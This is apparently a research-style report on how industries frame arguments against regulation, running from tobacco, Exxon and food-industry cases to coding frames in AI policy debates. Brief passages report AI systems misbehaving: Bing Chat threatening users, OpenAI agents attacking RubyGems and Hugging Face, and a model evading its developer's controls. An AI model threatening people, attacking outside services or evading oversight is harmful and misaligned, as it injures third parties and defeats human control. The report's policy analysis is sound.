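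Ulucanlar and colleagues list many such victories. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco got a voluntary advertising code in place of a planned law. Tobacco companies delayed large health warnings in Canada by 11 months. In the United States during the 1980s and 1990s, the industry used state preemption laws to stop local governments from passing strong tobacco rules.

These outcomes are better evidence of the industry's overall influence than of the influence of its framing. In one US state in 1985, the leaders of both chambers initially supported a higher cigarette tax and the House passed it, but the Senate voted it down after intense lobbying. Prior agreement with the industry can't easily explain that shift. But tobacco lobbyists also used campaign donations, gifts and threats to withdraw investment. In the model, arguments and actions are parts of one effort, so it can't be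 used to tell how much the arguments contributed. Ulucanlar and colleagues also list only successes, chosen to illustrate what the industry wanted.

### The flavour ban that disappeared

A rule on e-cigarettes allows a closer test, because drafts exist from before and after the lobbying. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked for comments on limiting flavours. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined the evidence in key comments from both sides. Opponents of flavour limits were more likely than supporters to rely on sources that were not peer-reviewed and had conflicts of interest.

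*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* (Hardie, McCool and Freeman, 2022) measured a similar pattern in New Zealand, comparing 21 industry submissions on a 2020 vaping bill with 36 from health organisations. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the industry's citations and 64% of the health organisations'. Sources with tobacco industry connections made up 15.5% and 4.3%, respectively. Of the industry's 18 tobacco-connected sources, 11 were peer-reviewed, so peer review did not guarantee independence.

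Both sides also used the same studies to reach opposite conclusions. Three of the most cited sources concerned vaping and smoking among young people. Fourteen health organisations used them to argue that youth vaping was high or that youth smoking was rising. Four other health organisations, and all three industry bodies that cited these sources, argued that youth vaping was negligible or was helping to reduce smoking. Hardie and colleagues attribute such splits to whether each side gives priority to smokers who want to quit or to teenagers. Checking the quality of the citations would not reveal this difference in framing.

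The American flavour ban was dropped even though the industry's evidence was weak. The FDA's draft of October 2015 would have taken flavoured fluids off the market within 90 days of the rule taking effect. The FDA sent the draft to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews the economic effects of major rules. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reconstructed the review using the draft, a database of meetings and thousands of pages that visitors had given to officials. Over 46 days, OMB held at least 44 meetings with industry representatives and about seven with public health experts. The final rule, published in May 2016, omitted the draft's flavour ban and more than 15 pages of evidence about flavours and young people.

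The officials' explanation matched the industry's frame. They told the newspaper that the burden on vape shops appeared to outweigh the potential health benefits. Cecilia Muñoz, who then led the White House's Domestic Policy Council, recalled that the question was whether it was reasonable to shut down these businesses "when the benefits and harms were still inconclusive". In the trade publication CSP Magazine, a vaping advocate named Stier says OMB officials asked for data on the importance of flavours. The American Thoracic Society's *Obama White House Strikes E-Cigarette Flavoring Rules* (2016) attributes the changes to OMB staff and describes the marked-up drafts that the White House releases for major rules.

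The result may still be partly due to officials already agreeing with the industry. Weighing costs against benefits is OMB's job. A lawyer at the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, had called the rule "disproportionately burdensome to small entities" in 2014, more than a year before the meetings, and later sat in on them. Muñoz also said the FDA had struggled to assess the economic effects. The industry had an advantage besides framing, since one of its representatives was a former OMB analyst who had helped prepare the proposed rule.

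Even so, this is the best evidence among the tobacco cases that an industry's description of a problem helped change the text of a rule. Someone who read only the public comments would have seen that the industry's evidence was weaker and might have expected the ban to survive, but it was deleted later, in a different office. To study influence on a federal rule on AI agents, an analyst would therefore need the White House meeting log and the marked-up draft as well as the comments.

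### Exxon's public and private language

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, studied 180 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed when the two merged in 1999. The documents were 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002, 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014, and 76 advertorials from 1972 to 2009. The advertorials were paid advertisements in the *New York Times*, written like opinion articles.

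Supran and Oreskes used software to find words that were unusually common in one group of documents compared with another, adjusting for the groups' different lengths. A second program sorted words that tended to occur together into topics. The researchers then read the advertorials to see how these words were used, and identified three frames. One presented climate science as uncertain, and another presented climate policy as a threat to prosperity. In the third, which they call "Fossil Fuel Savior", climate change is a risk that comes with meeting consumers' demand for energy, and the industry's technology will eventually solve it.

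The third frame shifts responsibility from the company that sells the fuel to the customer who burns it. The word "consumers" appears 21 times in the advertorials and never in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel combustion" appears once in the advertorials and 48 times in the internal documents. A 2007 advertorial gave readers tips for saving energy at home, although a 1982 internal memo had acknowledged a connection between "Exxon's major business" and rising carbon dioxide. Makers of AI agents could shift responsibility in the same way by blaming the unwanted laptop on a customer who forgot to set a spending limit. That might be partly true, just as consumer demand is one cause of emissions.

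The advertorials also began to mention climate "risk" more often. Before the merger, the word appeared in them three times, only once about the climate. From 2000 onwards, they mentioned climate risks 46 times, about once per advertorial. In a 2005 company report, ExxonMobil responded to a member of the public who had asked why it would not recognise that climate change was real. It replied that it recognised "the risk of climate change and its potential impact". Supran and Oreskes compare this with a 1996 R.J. Reynolds training manual, which told new employees to call smoking "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause".

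ExxonMobil rejected the study. In Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*, a company spokesman called the study part of a litigation strategy and said Oreskes had failed to disclose financial ties to a law firm that was suing the company. The researchers answered that Oreskes had billed the firm for 3.5 hours of work in 2017 and had not worked for it since. They said their unpaid help to other lawyers was not a conflict of interest either.

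The company had objected more specifically to a 2017 study by the same researchers, which used largely the same documents. In a journal comment reported in Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Exxon vice president Vijay Swarup argued that the study had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal documents, and that Greenpeace had cherry-picked the advertorials. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed every advertorial to the right company, and that only 4 percent of Mobil's advertorials were about climate change. Inside Climate News published some of the internal documents and shared a funder with the 2017 study, so it is not neutral here.

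Swarup's first objection also partly applies to the 2021 word counts, because they compare advertorials from Mobil and ExxonMobil with internal documents from Exxon. Word counts also depend on the type of document. The peer-reviewed papers contain "et al" 4,001 times and the advertorials never do, but that isn't evidence of concealment, and an advertisement aimed at the public will naturally mention consumers. The finding about "risk" is more reliable because it compares advertorials with advertorials, although the earlier ones were Mobil's and the later ones came from the merged company.

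None of these findings measures an effect on regulation. Supran and Oreskes show how Mobil framed climate change in public and how that differed from what the company wrote elsewhere. Mobil's advertorials argued against the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that the United States never ratified, but Supran and Oreskes did not test whether the advertorials changed a senator's vote or even a reader's opinion.

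### What food companies told the WHO

Researchers can check what companies put in public submissions without leaked files. In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) analysed 26 submissions to four WHO consultations on diet and disease held between 2016 and 2018. The submissions came from business associations that represent makers of ultra-processed food and soft drinks. The associations argued that regulation would fail or do damage, and that voluntary measures worked as well or better.

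The submissions contained 114 factual claims about policy, but only 56 cited evidence that the researchers could identify. That evidence came from 39 sources. Food companies had funded or had links to 26 of them (two-thirds), and 23 of the 39 (59%) had no external peer review. Only four were both independent and peer-reviewed.

The researchers also compared claims with the studies behind them. Six claims, all made by the International Council of Beverages Associations, relied on independent, peer-reviewed research, and all six misrepresented it to some degree. For example, the council told the WHO that a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California, had raised people's intake by 26 calories a day. That figure came from what people said they drank. The council left out the same study's sales data, which showed that sales of sugary drinks fell by 9.6% and sales of water rose by 15.6%.

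Five associations made all 56 of the claims with identifiable sources, so this is good evidence about how those associations used research but weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Lauber and colleagues also did not examine submissions from governments or health charities, which may have cited weak sources too. In New Zealand, 36% of the health organisations' citations were to work that had not been peer reviewed.

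The study did not test whether the submissions changed the WHO's recommendations. Lauber, Rutter and Gilmore (2021), in *Big food and the World Health Organization*, used internal industry documents and interviews to identify the industry's methods of influencing the WHO, such as building coalitions and taking part in drafting policy. Their findings, too, are mainly evidence that the industry tried to influence the WHO, rather than that it succeeded.

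### When the same arguments failed

In February 2019 London banned advertisements for food and drink high in fat, sugar or salt across its public transport network. *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions* (Lauber, Hunt and colleagues, 2021) used the policy dystopia model to analyse 38 industry responses to the city's consultation, obtained through freedom of information requests. Twenty-seven opposed the ban. Opponents made the familiar arguments that the ban would damage the economy and that the evidence for it was weak. They also offered voluntary alternatives, met officials many times and in some cases raised the possibility of legal action. The ban still took effect about three months after the city announced it.

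Several conditions differed from those of the American flavour ban:

- London's government was deciding what to allow on its own transport network, and a group inside that government developed the policy. The FDA had to send its draft to an office with a different job, which was to weigh economic costs.
- The ban had wide support from public health groups and from 82% of the citizens who answered the consultation.
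- The industry was divided. Some companies, mostly smaller ones, supported the ban.
- The WHO already regarded the evidence that food marketing affects children's diets as "unequivocal", and opponents produced little evidence of their own.

The study can't show which of these was decisive, because it covers only one city and only the industry's side. Access to officials was evidently not enough for the industry to win.

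Ethiopia's regulator held a 30-day consultation on a draft tobacco law in 2017. A tobacco company, commercial associations and tobacco farmers objected, but *Adopting a WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control-Based Tobacco Control Law* reports that the regulator "overwhelmingly sided with supporters". Health groups from Ethiopia and abroad campaigned for the draft, which followed an international tobacco control treaty that 180 countries had ratified by 2016. The treaty may have made it easier for officials to answer the claim that the rules were unreasonable.

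South Africa adopted a tax on sugary drinks despite industry objections. *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* sorted those objections using an adapted version of the policy dystopia model. The same kinds of argument therefore appear both when industries win and when they lose. Finding them in a docket on AI agents would show that companies are resisting a rule, but it would be almost no help in predicting whether they will succeed.

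An industry's defeat may also be temporary. New Zealand passed measures meant to bring smoking close to an end, and its government later repealed them. A study that ended when the law passed would have recorded a failure for the tobacco industry. *Looking back and planning ahead* uses the policy dystopia model to review the arguments for the repeal.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) directly compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies. They coded 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, often accompanied by claims that regulation stifles innovation. But a resemblance to tobacco tactics doesn't show that AI companies are succeeding, because those tactics sometimes fail.

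One difference is that few internal documents from AI companies are public. Freedom of information requests are a partial substitute. In the London case they produced 216 pages of emails after an average wait of 37 working days, with some passages blacked out, mostly to protect commercial interests. Such emails show what companies asked officials to do, but rarely whether the companies believed their own arguments. Analysts can therefore seldom support an accusation of deception against AI companies like the one against tobacco companies, but they need less evidence to support a claim of influence. The Los Angeles Times, for example, traced the disappearance of the flavour ban using government drafts, meeting records and the papers that lobbyists handed over.

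The harms of AI agents are also less settled than those of smoking. Researchers could show that a tobacco company was wrong when it said there was not enough evidence that smoking was dangerous, but a company that says nobody knows how often AI agents make unwanted purchases may be right. E-cigarettes are a better comparison than cigarettes because the technology was changing quickly, long-term data did not exist, and e-cigarettes could help some people while harming others. Hardie and colleagues note that official reviews in England and the United States read the e-cigarette evidence in broadly the same way but reached fundamentally different policy positions. People who agree on the facts about agents could likewise disagree about whether convenience or protection from mistakes should come first.

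AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some of their leaders warn the public about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The policy dystopia model has no category for such warnings, because the companies it describes deny or minimise harm. A warning could be sincere, help a large company win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or draw attention away from ordinary problems such as refunds. More than one of these could be true of the same company.

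ExxonMobil's use of "risk" shows that a company can acknowledge a danger and still oppose binding rules against it. It is fairer to judge AI companies by the remedies they attach to their warnings than to assume they are doing the same. The relevant evidence is which remedy a company proposes, whether it would bind the company's own products, and whether the company still supports it once a bill has a chance of passing. Critics who dismiss the warnings as a ploy should have to show the same kind of evidence.

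Part of the analysis is easier when AI companies disagree publicly. If one developer asks for mandatory testing and another for voluntary guidance, an analyst is more likely to find that a rule contains details only one of them proposed.

Some of the measures also need adjusting for AI. Whether sources were peer reviewed distinguished the two sides in New Zealand, but this would be a poor measure here, because Tran and colleagues found that commenters of every type cite preprints (papers released before peer review). It would be better to check funding, including that of any scientists, small businesses or consumer groups that repeat a company's argument. Comparing each claim with the study it cites works in any field, and it can expose selective quotation by safety groups as readily as by companies.

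## Identifying and coding the frames used about AI

Comparing what AI companies tell officials with what officials later write requires a consistent way to decide which frame a passage contains. Without one, readers tend to find the frame they expect. Researchers therefore write a codebook, a list of labels with rules for applying them, and check whether two people using it separately reach the same answers.

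### Building a codebook

Frame labels should come from the texts. An analyst can start with a few dozen documents from every side of the argument, such as company letters, agency notices, union statements and safety groups' reports, and note the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy in each. Passages that share a problem and a remedy become a candidate frame. An analyst who reads only industry letters at this stage will have no labels for critics' frames, and the count will exaggerate the industry's share.

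Each label needs rules about what it includes and excludes. For "red tape", they might be:

- Definition: the speaker presents the paperwork, delay or duplication that a rule causes as the problem.
- Include complaints about forms, audits, waiting times or having to report the same thing twice.
- Exclude claims that a rule would stop a company from building a product (label these "stifles innovation") and complaints that states' rules differ ("patchwork").
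- Do not apply the label because of the word "burdensome" alone, which could refer to any cost.

Suppose a letter opposing payment approvals for AI agents contains the sentence "Start-ups will be filling in compliance forms while China ships products." A coder would label it with three frames: red tape, small firms and the race with China. If coders could choose only one, they would have to guess which mattered most to the writer.

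The codebook should also record who is speaking and whether the speaker endorses the frame. A consumer group that writes "this is not red tape" is rejecting the frame, but a simple word search would count the phrase as a use of it. When Birhane and colleagues coded news articles about AI regulation, they had their coders copy out the excerpt that supported each label, so the labels can be checked against the text.

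Two coders then label the same passages without conferring, measure how often they agree, and rewrite the rules that caused disagreements. They should test the new rules on fresh passages, because they will remember the agreed answers to the old ones. The rules should be final before counting begins, because an analyst who adjusts them while watching the totals can unknowingly push the result towards the expected one.

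### A working list of frames

These frames recur in arguments about AI rules, and each implies a remedy. The first eight are a reasonable starting list for a codebook. The last three cover critics and companies that present themselves as responsible.

- Regulation stifles innovation. In 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about a safety bill, SB 1047. They were worried about its effect on "the innovation economy of California", according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a critical account of the industry. The remedy is to pass no new rule or repeal an old one.
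- Red tape. Birhane and colleagues found phrases such as "regulatory burden" and "cutting red tape". The remedy is to simplify, merge or delay duties.
- National interest and the race with China. The same researchers found warnings about "falling behind" and "the AI race". President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports. The remedy is lighter rules at home, sometimes with public support for the industry.
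- A patchwork of laws. Birhane and colleagues' nearest label is "inconsistent rules". Their example is a 2024 Meta statement that presented local rules as an obstacle to AI that can "accurately understand important regional languages". The remedy is one uniform rule, which in the United States usually means preemption.
- Existing law is enough. "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" ask Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. The remedy is to enforce current law.
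- More evidence first. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a line quoted by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The remedy is research now and binding rules later, if at all.
- Burden on small firms. Critics say the rules that large developers want would "entrench incumbents against smaller rivals", in the words of Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The remedy is an exemption for small developers, or duties that grow with size.
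- Catastrophic risk. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Remedies include mandatory testing, a government power to block a model, and a slowdown.
- Corporate power. In Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium*, critics describe AI firms "acting like the kings of their own kingdom". They want bans on the worst uses, testing before release, limits on data collection, and antitrust enforcement.
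- Harm happening now. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "threats that are currently causing harm", such as discriminatory AI systems. The remedy is to regulate present uses and enforce the law against them.
- The responsible developer. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Associated Press that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The remedy is testing by the companies, perhaps with outside auditors.

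Coders should record the remedy separately from the frame, because people can use the same frame to ask for different things. Wimbish and Dayen are hostile to the large AI companies and want officials to use the powers they already have. A company that says existing law is enough may want no new statute. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), others would change existing laws to adapt them to AI. Opponents of regulation and opponents of the largest developers also both use the small-firm frame.

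### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each contains the red tape frame.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: present | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: absent | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder marks the frame as present in 30% of passages. If both labelled at random at that rate, they would agree on "present" 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the time and on "absent" 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

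Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but stricter researchers want about 0.8 before they rely on a label. These cut-offs are conventions, so it is more useful to ask how the disagreements would affect the finding.

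In this example, both coders found the frame in 20 passages and at least one of them found it in 40. That is enough to say that the frame is fairly common, but not that companies use it more than consumer groups if the totals are 32% and 25%, or that its use rose by five points in a year. The coders disagreed about 20 of the 100 passages, a larger share than either difference. With a kappa of 0.52, the rules should be improved and tested again. The kappa is also uncertain because the sample has only 100 passages, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.71.

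Kappa also doesn't show whether one coder finds the frame more often than the other. Neither did here, because the 20 disputed passages split evenly, so the likely cause of the disagreement is vague rules about borderline cases. If coder A had marked the frame "present" in 18 of the 20, A would have found it in 38 passages and B in only 22, yet kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.54.

Rare frames can produce a low kappa even when coders agree on most passages. If, out of 100 passages, both coders found a frame in 2, neither found it in 88, and each alone found it in 5, they would agree 90% of the time but have a kappa of only 0.23. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of the coders' agreements and disagreements along with the kappa.

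Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because coders can share a bias. Two coders who distrust the industry, for example, might label every mention of cost a "red tape" argument. Pairing coders who disagree about AI regulation is an easy safeguard.

### What Birhane and colleagues counted

Birhane and colleagues' study, published in May 2026, shows how much the choice of texts and labels can affect a count. Its main subject was capture mechanisms, meaning the ways in which companies may gain influence over regulation. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and combined what they found with earlier research on capture. The final list has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

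- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move to industry jobs
- market influence, such as setting standards through a dominant position
- evasion of the law
- influence over knowledge and public debate

The team then coded 100 news articles from two sources. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around four events: the EU AI Act's final negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To find these, the team collected 24,629 search results, kept Reuters articles with certain words in their titles, removed irrelevant ones, and sampled from the remaining 181. Birhane and colleagues say in their public summary that all 100 articles came from around the four events, but in the paper they say this only of the 75 Reuters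 articles.

They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the hand-picked set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. In 49 articles they also found a narrative that justified the capture. The table shows the share of articles with some of these narratives and mechanisms.

| | Hand-picked (25) | Reuters (75) | All (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
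| Any justifying narrative | 52% | 48% | 49% |
| Regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% | 16% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% | 15% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Inconsistent rules | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% | 12% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% | 10% |

The innovation narrative appears in one more article than the red tape narrative. In the hand-picked set, red tape is more common, and it would have been slightly more common overall if half the articles had come from each set. The ranking therefore depends on how many articles the team took from each set.

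The gap in lobbying is much larger. The researchers had collected the hand-picked articles because they concerned regulation and capture, so the 40% mostly reflects the researchers' interests. The 3% from Reuters doesn't measure how common lobbying is either, since much of it happens in private and Reuters can report it only when someone reveals it.

The title filter may also have affected the results. It selected for words such as "antitrust", "regulat*" and the names of large companies, which favour stories about companies in trouble with regulators. This may partly explain why evasion of the law was the most common category apart from influence over public debate.

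Two people coded each article independently. Before discussing their labels, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve when coders can choose several mechanisms from a list of 27, so the complete lack of overlap in more than a third of the articles is a more serious problem than the low number of exact matches. Birhane and colleagues do not report a kappa.

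The pairs then agreed on final labels through discussion and dropped any for which one coder thought the evidence was too weak. For example, one coder had labelled a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government. The team narrowed that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article. Such discussion catches mistakes and improves the rules, but it doesn't show that another team using the same codebook would arrive at 249. To test that, the coders would have needed another independent round with the final rules.

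The narrative figures are even less certain. Coders described the narratives in their own words, and the team later sorted these descriptions into 11 groups, so the agreement figures for mechanisms do not cover them. The coders also looked only for narratives that seemed to justify capture, so the study can't show whether industry frames were more common than critics' frames in the same articles.

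Some of the mechanism labels, such as "playing victim" and "ethics washing", require the coder to judge whether a company is acting in good faith. Another label, "government adopting industry framing", applies when officials repeat the industry's position while ignoring or diminishing others. That is close to the conclusion an analyst of influence is trying to test, so the analyst should not use it as an input. With a neutral codebook, coders would record what the official and the company each said, with dates, and analysts would compare the statements later.

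Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which is more than their counts can support. The study is better evidence that arguments about innovation and red tape recur in news about AI regulation. Officials adopting the industry's framing appeared together with the competitiveness narrative in eight articles, more than with any other narrative, so official documents about competitiveness are a good place to start looking for that framing.

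### When "more evidence first" means delay

Calls for more evidence are difficult to code because a person can make them out of scientific caution or to postpone a rule indefinitely. Casper and colleagues collected such calls from a wide range of people. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep the existing regulatory regime until people understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no past data with which to calibrate estimates of catastrophic risk. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

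There is a good case for this position. A binding rule can be costly and hard to reverse, and legislators who misjudge a risk may burden useful products without addressing the real danger. Bommasani and colleagues still supported incident reporting, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role in any of it.

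Casper and colleagues answer that waiting will not be enough to produce the evidence, because companies control much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Effects on society are also harder to measure than scores on a standard test, and a dangerous system may work well for years before it fails. A government that waits for evidence may therefore neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

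Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

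They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the United States had only one in place in February 2025, a government AI institute. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed are largely process rules.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest, and now disagree mainly about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" and point out that the leading developers have already promised to assess their models' risks. That argument is persuasive when applied to OpenAI, but less so for a small firm covered by a badly chosen threshold. They also acknowledge the industry's fear that reports could lead to stricter rules later, but reply that this would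 happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Their other arguments are weaker. They show that 5 of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. They also set a passage from the 2024 congressional letter beside testimony on tobacco from 1965 and an article against climate action from 1990, and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but this doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong.

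A codebook can separate requests for evidence from delay by recording whether the speaker supports a way of getting the evidence. Suppose a company opposes mandatory payment approvals, arguing that nobody knows how often AI agents buy things their users did not want. If it supports a rule that developers must log and report such purchases, it is asking for evidence. If it opposes that rule too, its position amounts to delay, whatever its motive.

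The AI Now Institute describes SB 1047 as a set of basic documentation and review requirements for the largest companies, so at least part of the bill was process regulation. Some members of Congress opposed it on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of catastrophic harm, but the bill might have produced such evidence.

### The dispute over safety as a frame

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. According to Mills, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, and OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards on September 21. Many critics think the companies gain from talking about safety but disagree about how.

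One view is that companies use safety work to hold off binding law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Companies voluntarily commit to adding certain safeguards if these tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Yew and Judge point out that companies call the tests rigorous when explaining these commitments but "nascent" when discussing legislation. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

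The developer of a shopping agent could argue in the same way that its spending tests are good enough to reassure customers but too new to write into law. These claims can both be true, because a rough test can be useful to a careful company and still be a poor basis for fines. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail. Their evidence is mainly companies' statements, plus a few outcomes that matched what companies wanted. For example, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. Yew and Judge do not test whether the exemption had other causes.

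The companies' records give this view some support. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". It says that 15 months later the company was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It first opposed SB 1047, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

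Other critics think the large developers do want binding rules, because the rules would favour them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says big business has no need to capture the rules because it is the "father of the regulations". The investor Joe Lonsdale warns that fear-driven rules could entrench dominant firms, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. His warning carries some weight because he has invested in Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the warnings about AI come just as cheaper Chinese models erode the American companies' commercial advantage. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues for regulating AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

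Critics also complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the debate had returned to existential risk while neglecting dangers such as military AI that already kills people. Deepak P. (2024) worries in *AI Safety* that the idea can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety".

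The companies reply that the risk is real. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move too slowly for a technology that in four years went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

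Recent incidents support part of their case. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems and, two months later, the AI company Hugging Face, according to a newspaper report that Wimbish and Dayen cite. These attacks show that agents can cause harm outside the company that runs them, though the harm was far short of human extinction.

Guesses about motive do not settle the dispute. The Associated Press suggests the companies want to look like cautious market leaders before they sell shares to the public. But Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because of "everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen suspect the real reason for a slowdown is how fast the companies are spending money.

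Each explanation for why companies invoke safety leads to different predictions. If companies invoke safety to avoid legislation, they should praise voluntary tests and oppose binding bills. If they use it against rivals, they should support binding duties that cost smaller firms more. If they are sincere, they should accept rules that are expensive for themselves, even when a rival escapes them. Analysts can check these predictions by dividing the catastrophic-risk label by the remedy proposed, such as voluntary commitments, mandatory tests, a power to block models, or permission for companies to coordinate.

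Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico report. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Merchant (2026) quotes the report in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* and calls the bill "a bad joke".

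A power to block models is binding, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants only voluntary rules. The high threshold is consistent with Shoker's complaint, because the government could not use this power against an agent that buys unwanted laptops. Politico reports that the wording mirrors California's AI laws, so an analyst should compare the texts before crediting Anthropic with the definitions. To test whether the bill would hurt smaller rivals, the analyst would need to know which developers it covers and what compliance would cost them.

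## Analysing public comments on AI policy

Public comments suit analysis with a codebook because companies, unions, researchers and private citizens all answer the same request in writing. One very large set concerns the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The government asked for views that February and posted 10,068 responses in April. Several teams have analysed them and describe the commenters quite differently, partly because each cleaned and divided the data in its own way.

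### Choosing dockets and obtaining the comments

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "AI" and "Frontier Model", and narrowed the 208 results to their 40 dockets. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, which makes sense in a study of evidence that officials took seriously. But this would exclude a docket in which companies persuaded an agency to abandon a proposal on AI agents, so it could hide an industry's most complete victories. A search for AI terms would also miss a general rule on who may authorise a card payment, even though the rule would apply to an agent that buys a laptop.

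Agencies do not always keep their dockets separate. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) office, which handled the Action Plan comments, also requested comments on a national AI research strategy. NITRD posted 333 responses but said it would also consider comments already submitted on the Action Plan. An analyst who downloaded only the 333 responses would miss most of the material available to officials.

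Collecting every comment can take effort. Before the official release of the Action Plan responses, journalists had to rely on submissions that groups published or shared, as Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* did. Such round-ups favour organisations that want publicity. Tran and colleagues filed freedom of information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public. Even an official file may be incomplete. NITRD removed duplicate and "non-responsive" submissions from the Action Plan responses before it posted them, so nobody can use the file to measure how many people joined a mass comment campaign.

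### What cleaning removes

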